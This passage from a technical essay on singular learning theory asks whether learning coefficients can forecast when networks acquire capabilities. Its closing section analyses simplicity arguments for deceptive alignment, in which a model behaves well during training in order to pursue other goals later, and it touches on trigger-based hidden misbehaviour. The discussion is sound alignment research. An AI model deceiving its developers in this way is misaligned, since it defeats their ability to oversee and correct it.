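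The temperature causes a similar problem. Urdshals and colleagues used nβ = 30 for every model because the standard choice, β = 1/log n, gave unstable estimates. In theory the choice should matter little, because the estimator multiplies by nβ to cancel its effect, but in practice it changes the result. They cite a proof by Zhongtian Chen and Murfet that the temperature determines how fine a structure in the loss the sampler can detect. Estimates at one temperature could therefore follow a smooth curve across sizes and still describe the network at a coarser scale than λ does.

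Measurements from other language models cannot supply the missing trend. Lau and colleagues trained a two-layer, 3.4-million-parameter transformer ten times. The estimated λ was a small fraction of the parameter count. It varied little between runs, so randomness in training should not make it much harder to fit a curve. But they used a different spring strength, sampler and architecture, so their estimate does not belong on the same curve as those for Pythia. Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated coefficients for single attention heads in a four-layer transformer, but only to compare how stable the samplers were.

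Even a reliable curve for whole language models would not give the λ of a particular missing capability, because the estimate for a Pythia model reflects everything the model has learned about its training text, from spelling to facts about the world. To extrapolate the λ of one capability, researchers would need to isolate that capability in several smaller models that already have it, for example by measuring the loss only on text that requires it.

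## Ranking future capabilities by estimated coefficient

To rank the capabilities a network lacks by when they will appear, researchers would need an estimate of λ for each one. They would also need to know how much each one reduces the loss and how large the terms missing from the crossover rule are. Finally, they would need some reason to think that gradient descent acquires solutions in the order in which the Bayesian posterior comes to favor them.

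The average amount by which a capability lowers the loss is how often it helps multiplied by how much it helps each time. For example, suppose a capability lowers a language model's loss by 2 on one token in 10,000, an average reduction of 0.0002 per token. If the capability adds 1,000 to λ, the crossover comes when n / log n is 5 million, which is about 92 million tokens if we treat tokens as independent data points. Halving how often the capability helps doubles n / log n at the crossover, as does doubling what it adds to λ. A simple capability that rarely helps can therefore arrive after a complex one that helps often.

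### How an error in λ changes the order

Suppose solution A would lower the loss by 0.01 and add 40 to λ, while solution B would lower the loss by 0.005 and add 10. Then n / log n is 4,000 for A and 2,000 for B, so B comes first. But if the figure for A comes from a construction, it is only an upper bound, and the true order depends on how loose it is:

| True extra λ of A | A's crossover (data points) | B's crossover (data points) | Which comes first |
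|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no overshoot) | about 43,000 | about 20,000 | B |
| 20 (overshoot by a factor of 2) | about 20,000 | about 20,000 | Tie |
| 10 (overshoot by a factor of 4) | about 9,100 | about 20,000 | A |

Factors of two and four are not extreme, since one simple bound for a tanh network with 100 hidden units was ten times too high. They also apply only to the extra λ, not to A's whole coefficient, so if the current solution has λ = 100, overestimating A's coefficient by just 17% (140 instead of 120) removes B's lead.

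An error in the current solution's coefficient also affects the ranking. It shifts the extra λ of A and B by the same amount, but we divide that shift by a different loss saving for each. If the current solution has λ = 80 instead of 100, A adds 60 and B adds 30. Both ratios are then 6,000, and the two solutions tie at about 67,000 data points.

Let R be the ratio of extra λ to loss saved. If we know R_A to within a factor of f_A and R_B to within a factor of f_B, we can be sure of their order only if the larger estimate divided by the smaller exceeds f_A × f_B. In the example, the estimates differ by a factor of 2, so even knowing each to within a factor of 1.5 would not be enough, because the combined error could be a factor of 2.25.

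The condition is less strict when the only error is slack in the upper bounds. Slack in B's bound would only move B earlier, so B still comes before A as long as A's bound is less than twice A's true coefficient. But we can't establish that without a lower bound on A's coefficient.

Estimates can give a rough order of many capabilities even when their errors are too large to order neighbours. Suppose ten capabilities have ratios spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale over a factor of 1,000, so that each ratio is about 2.15 times the one before. With a combined error of a factor of four, we could not order adjacent capabilities, but we could order any two that were at least two places apart.

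### The terms that the rule leaves out

The constant in the free energy can change the order even if every λ is exact. If B carries an extra constant c compared with the current solution, its crossover occurs when 0.005n = 10 log n + c. If c is about 107, B's crossover moves to 43,000 data points, the same as A's. For the hand-built ReLU network with 95 spare units, the corresponding penalty was about 130 under one prior and 1,730 under another.

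The log log n terms can also matter. Murfet says in AXRP that the multiplicity in deep linear networks rises and falls by larger and larger amounts as the depth increases. Aoyagi's theorem gives the multiplicity as a(N − a) + 1, where N is the number of weight matrices and a is the remainder from the formula for λ. With ten matrices of width 100, the multiplicity is 1 for a map of rank 10 and 26 for a map of rank 15. At a million data points, this difference lowers the free energy of the rank-15 solution by about 66 relative to the rank-10 solution, as much as lowering its λ by nearly 5.

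Murfet also speculates that the constant could account for the effects of a network's starting weights. Deep linear networks that start with very small weights learn in distinct stages, while those with larger starting weights behave more like a model with fixed features. If he is right, two networks with the same architecture and training data could acquire capabilities in different orders because their starting weights came from different distributions.

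### When one capability changes the cost of another

The example compares A and B separately with the current solution. That is enough if they are independent additions to the network, so that their loss savings and extra coefficients add. B then arrives at about 20,000 data points and A at about 43,000.

If A and B are rival ways of doing the same thing, A has to replace B. A reduces the loss by only 0.005 more than B does and adds 30 more to λ, so the switch comes at about 67,000 data points. A might instead be able to reuse parts of B. If this lowers A's extra λ from 40 to 30 while A still reduces the loss by 0.01, A appears at about 31,000 data points.

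| Relation between A and B | A's crossover after B |
|---|---|
| Independent | about 43,000 |
| Rivals | about 67,000 |
| A reuses parts of B | about 31,000 |

To rank many capabilities, researchers would therefore have to estimate how much each one would add to λ given the capabilities the network already has, not just its separate coefficient. They would also have to update these estimates as the network learns.

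### Does gradient descent follow the Bayesian order?

Chen and colleagues state that switches in the posterior need not be related to switches during training. Two regions of the parameter space may be far apart or separated by a high barrier. In their toy model, gradient descent never reached the hexagon that the posterior preferred.

Murfet is more optimistic about comparing similar solutions than very different ones. If two solutions are completely different, he says in AXRP, the outcome depends on the path of training through large parts of the parameter space, which is hard to translate into Bayesian terms. But when a network can take one of two fairly similar next steps, where one lowers the loss more and the other adds less complexity, the theory gives a prediction about the posterior that researchers can test against training. He calls this the most grounded use of the theory at present.

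A ranking of capabilities also needs to predict timing, and Lakkapragada directly tested whether free energy does. The hypothesis is based on chemistry, where reactions slow exponentially as the energy barrier rises. For a network, the logarithm of the waiting time should vary linearly with the change in free energy.

Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, using 40% of the table for training, and measured the coefficient before and after they generalised. The analysis includes only the 168 networks that generalised. The fitted line sloped downward, but the R² was low.

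Lakkapragada counts the downward slope as support, but the paper defines the change as the free energy before the transition minus the free energy after, and with that definition its formula predicts an upward slope. The other 332 runs would also matter to the result, because a network that had not generalised by the end of training might have done so later, and leaving such runs out removes the longest waits.

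A second experiment used 60 toy models of superposition, each trained for 4,500 steps. Lakkapragada smoothed the loss curve and counted a segment as a transition if it made up at least 10% of the total fall in loss. The fitted line sloped upward with this method, but downward with a simpler one that didn't use smoothing. Lakkapragada calls this experiment inconclusive.

These results are weak evidence either way, and even a strong relation would not have been a forecast, because the coefficients came from networks that had already made the transition. The hypothesis also uses the wrong quantity. In chemistry, the energy difference between the start and end states determines which is more stable, while the barrier between them determines how fast the reaction goes. Lakkapragada measured the difference and lists a method for estimating the barrier as future work.

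### Waiting for the missing parts

Dong (2026) makes the same distinction in general terms in *The Kinetics of Training*, arguing that "a free energy is not a rate". On this account, a capability appears when the last few parts of its circuit line up at once, and having all but one of them gives almost no benefit. The wait should then depend on how many parts are missing, not on the size of the finished circuit.

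Dong tested this on a task whose answer is the parity of several bits (whether the number of ones is odd). Some of the bits alone don't help predict the answer, so partial progress doesn't lower the loss. With three parts missing in each case, a network that had two parts of a five-part circuit took 1.19 to 1.37 times as long to finish as one that had none of a three-part circuit.

The crossover rule also depends only on the missing parts, since it uses the difference between two coefficients. But the two accounts differ in how quickly the wait grows. If each part adds the same amount to λ, going from two missing parts to four roughly doubles the crossover sample size. In Dong's rate law, each missing part multiplies the wait by a constant factor. That factor was about 5.8 in one of the small test tasks, so two more parts would make the wait about 33 times as long. In real language models,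 Dong's fit gives a factor of only about 1.26 per part, or 1.6 for two parts, which is close to the crossover rule's doubling.

Dong also found that the order in which a network sees its data can prevent it from learning a capability at all. Dong withheld the data for a capability, trained the network on other text, and then added the missing data. The longer the delay, the longer the network took to learn the capability, and past a certain point it never did. The validation loss fell smoothly throughout. Resetting only the weights that determine which positions the attention heads attend to restored the ability to learn in six runs out of six, while resetting the weights that determine what the heads copy restored it in none.

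Training a network for too long on other data can affect whether it can still reach a solution, but doesn't change the finished solution's λ or loss. Dong's physical account of the rate law relies on an unproved assumption about the randomness of training, but the loss of learnability is an experimental result that doesn't depend on that assumption. The experiments cover models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

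### Solutions that nobody has thought of

A network may learn a capability through a solution that nobody has constructed. If that solution has a lower λ than the known one, the capability can appear much earlier than expected from the known solution.

In modular addition, for example, someone who had never thought of placing numbers around a circle might assume that a network has to memorise the table. At p = 113, the estimated λ for memorising 80% of the table is about 5,100, half the number of training pairs. The idealised count for one Fourier circuit gives 226, less than a twentieth as much. The memorising figure is correct for a network that memorises, but it would badly mislead anyone using it to predict when a network could learn to add.

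The unknown route might also be a shortcut that gives most, but not all, of the benefit. Suppose that A lowers the loss by 0.01 and adds 40 to λ, as before, but a rule of thumb lowers the loss by 0.009 and adds only 4. The network switches to the rule of thumb at about 3,600 data points. Moving from there to A lowers the loss by only another 0.001 and adds another 36 to λ, so the network doesn't switch to A until about 470,000. Someone who knew only about A would have predicted a single switch at 43,000, well after the network had gained most of the benefit but long before it switched to A.

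An upper bound on A's coefficient still gives a latest crossover, although the Bayesian learner may leave the current solution for something other than A. So an upper bound can show that a capability may come early, but to show that it must come late, we would need a lower bound on the coefficient of every solution that has the capability, including those nobody has imagined.

Some proofs do cover every route to a solution, but they concern the difficulty of finding it, not its λ. Dong cites one for sparse parity, where the answer depends on k unknown bits out of n. The result applies to any algorithm that learns only from averages known to limited precision, including limited-precision gradient methods. The number of averages the algorithm requests, divided by the square of the error permitted in each, must grow at least like n^k.

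With 100 bits, the search difficulty n^k is 10,000 for two relevant bits and 10 billion for five, a millionfold increase. But a ReLU network can compute parity with about one hidden unit per relevant bit, so it needs only about 2.5 times as many units for five bits as for two. A bound on the coefficient based on these units would rise by a similar factor. Two capabilities can therefore have similar coefficients even if a network learns them at very different times.

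### Forecasts that researchers have made

Nobody appears to have published a forecast, based on learning coefficients, of the order in which a language model will acquire its abilities. Researchers have used the coefficient to identify stages of training after the fact, and have forecast the arrival of abilities by other means.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, predicts when small transformers will form induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and help the model repeat whatever followed it. They depend on a simpler previous-token head, which attends to the token just before the current one. Howe trained 30 transformers that differed only in their random seeds. The time at which the previous-token head formed predicted when each network would acquire this copying ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977 and a typical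 warning of 975 steps.

Howe then applied the rule, unchanged, to new networks. The ability appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with a wider network and in nine of ten with a different artificial language. In a third language, the previous-token head was useful for another purpose, so it formed even in networks that Howe had prevented from learning induction, and the rule gave a false alarm in all ten cases. Requiring a second signal, an early rise in the model's ability to copy, removed the false alarms.

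These forecasts predict when one known ability will arrive, based on a known part of its circuit. They do not rank several abilities, but they show that a convincing test of coefficients would involve fixing the predicted order before training, including networks that cannot acquire some of the abilities, and reporting how often the forecast was wrong.

Language models do seem to acquire capabilities in a consistent order. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracks when models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, reach fixed levels of accuracy on a set of tasks. The orders were similar across 45 pairs of models, with a correlation of 0.81, and models mostly learned composite tasks after their components. The paper also uses the models' internal representations to predict how accuracy on new composite tasks will change during training. These predictions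 explained 68% to 84% of the variation.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) compares two models trained on different mixtures of the same synthetic task. Both models learned the examples in broadly the same order, but the positions of individual examples differed, especially among those learned late. Even a perfect measure of complexity might therefore predict only a rough order.

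For abilities that existing models already have, a forecast from coefficients would have to improve on copying the order seen in another model. Coefficients would be more valuable for an ability that no model has yet, because there is no earlier order to copy, but the forecast would then have to be based on constructions or extrapolation.

### Ranking dispositions by simplicity

Some arguments in AI safety use simplicity to predict what kind of goals a trained model will have. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk from 2022, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger compares three kinds of model that behave equally well in training:

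- **Internally aligned** models want exactly what their developers want.
- **Corrigibly aligned** models want to find out what the developers want and then do it.
- **Deceptively aligned** models want something else and behave well so that they can pursue it later.

Hubinger treats each model as a world model, a procedure for reaching goals, and a goal. All three kinds need roughly the same world model and procedure, so they differ mainly in the length of code needed to specify the goal. An internally aligned model has to specify everything the developers want. A deceptive model can have any long-term goal, even a very simple one, because it can work out how to behave from its knowledge of the training process. Hubinger concludes that deception becomes the simplest option as the developers' objective gets more complex. He also notes that a deceptive model has the disadvantage of needing extra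 computation to work out how to behave.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, distinguishes the length of a program that describes the model's algorithm from the number of parameters the network uses to run it. He thinks deceptive models probably can have simpler goals, but the difference may be tiny. Every capable model already has to represent concepts such as honesty, so its goal only needs to point to the right concept. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, the deceptive model would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion. Deceptive reasoning might also need parameters of its own.

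Murfet's distinction between λ and program length applies here too. In AXRP he says the quantity the posterior favors is "not description length", as programs that correct their own errors illustrate. He says the concern about deception may still be justified, but that this step in the argument is not.

An intuitive ranking can fail, as one of Lakkapragada's experiments shows. Lakkapragada compared two models of a wave-like function, a wide ReLU network meant to memorise the data and a linear model built from waves. The ReLU network had the lower estimated coefficient, although one would expect the linear model to be simpler.

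Carlsmith's 50 parameters can be converted into a rough difference in λ. Each fixed parameter adds at most ½ to λ, so the deceptive model's λ would be lower by at most 25. At a trillion data points, log n is 27.6, so its free energy would be lower by up to about 690. If the two models had exactly the same loss, a difference of 690 would be decisive for a Bayesian learner, however small a share of the network's capacity the 50 parameters take up. But an honest model could make up the difference if its loss were lower by 0.0000000007 per data point.

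The difference might also be much smaller than 690. If the network stores each bit so that small changes in the weights have no effect, choosing one goal among 2⁵⁰ adds 50 log 2, or about 35, to the free energy. This term stays constant as the number of data points grows, so it adds nothing to λ.

Hubinger argues that many different goals would make a model deceptive. If these goals correspond to separate settings of the weights, more goals raise the total probability of deception but leave λ unchanged. If the model's goal can vary smoothly without affecting its behaviour in training, the weights that encode the goal are free directions, and each can lower λ by up to ½. The extra reasoning needed for deception could cancel this reduction by fixing other weights. For example, if the goal leaves 50 weights free, the reasoning fixes 60, and each weight changes λ by ½, the honest model's λ is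 5 lower.

To replace these guesses with an estimate, researchers would have to choose an architecture and a data distribution, since λ is not defined without them. They would then need a way to tell which weights count as deceptive. The training loss cannot separate deceptive weights from the others, because by assumption both perform equally well in training. Researchers would have to examine the model's internals or test it in situations outside the training data.

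They would also need weights of each kind. One option is to train small models to have a hidden objective and compare them with honest models of the same size. But the estimate would depend on the data used for the measurement. If a model misbehaves only in response to a trigger that the data never contain, changing the weights responsible for the misbehaviour doesn't affect the loss, so these weights add nothing to λ. The estimate would then cover only the part of the deceptive reasoning that affects behaviour in training.

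Finally, a difference of 25 would be very hard to measure. If each model had a coefficient of just one million, the estimates would have to be accurate to within about 0.001%, while errors of several percent are common even in small networks with known coefficients. Murfet describes a restricted version of the coefficient that could reduce this problem. Researchers hold most of the network fixed and vary only one part, such as a single attention head. To use it here, they would first have to find the weights that encode the model's goal.
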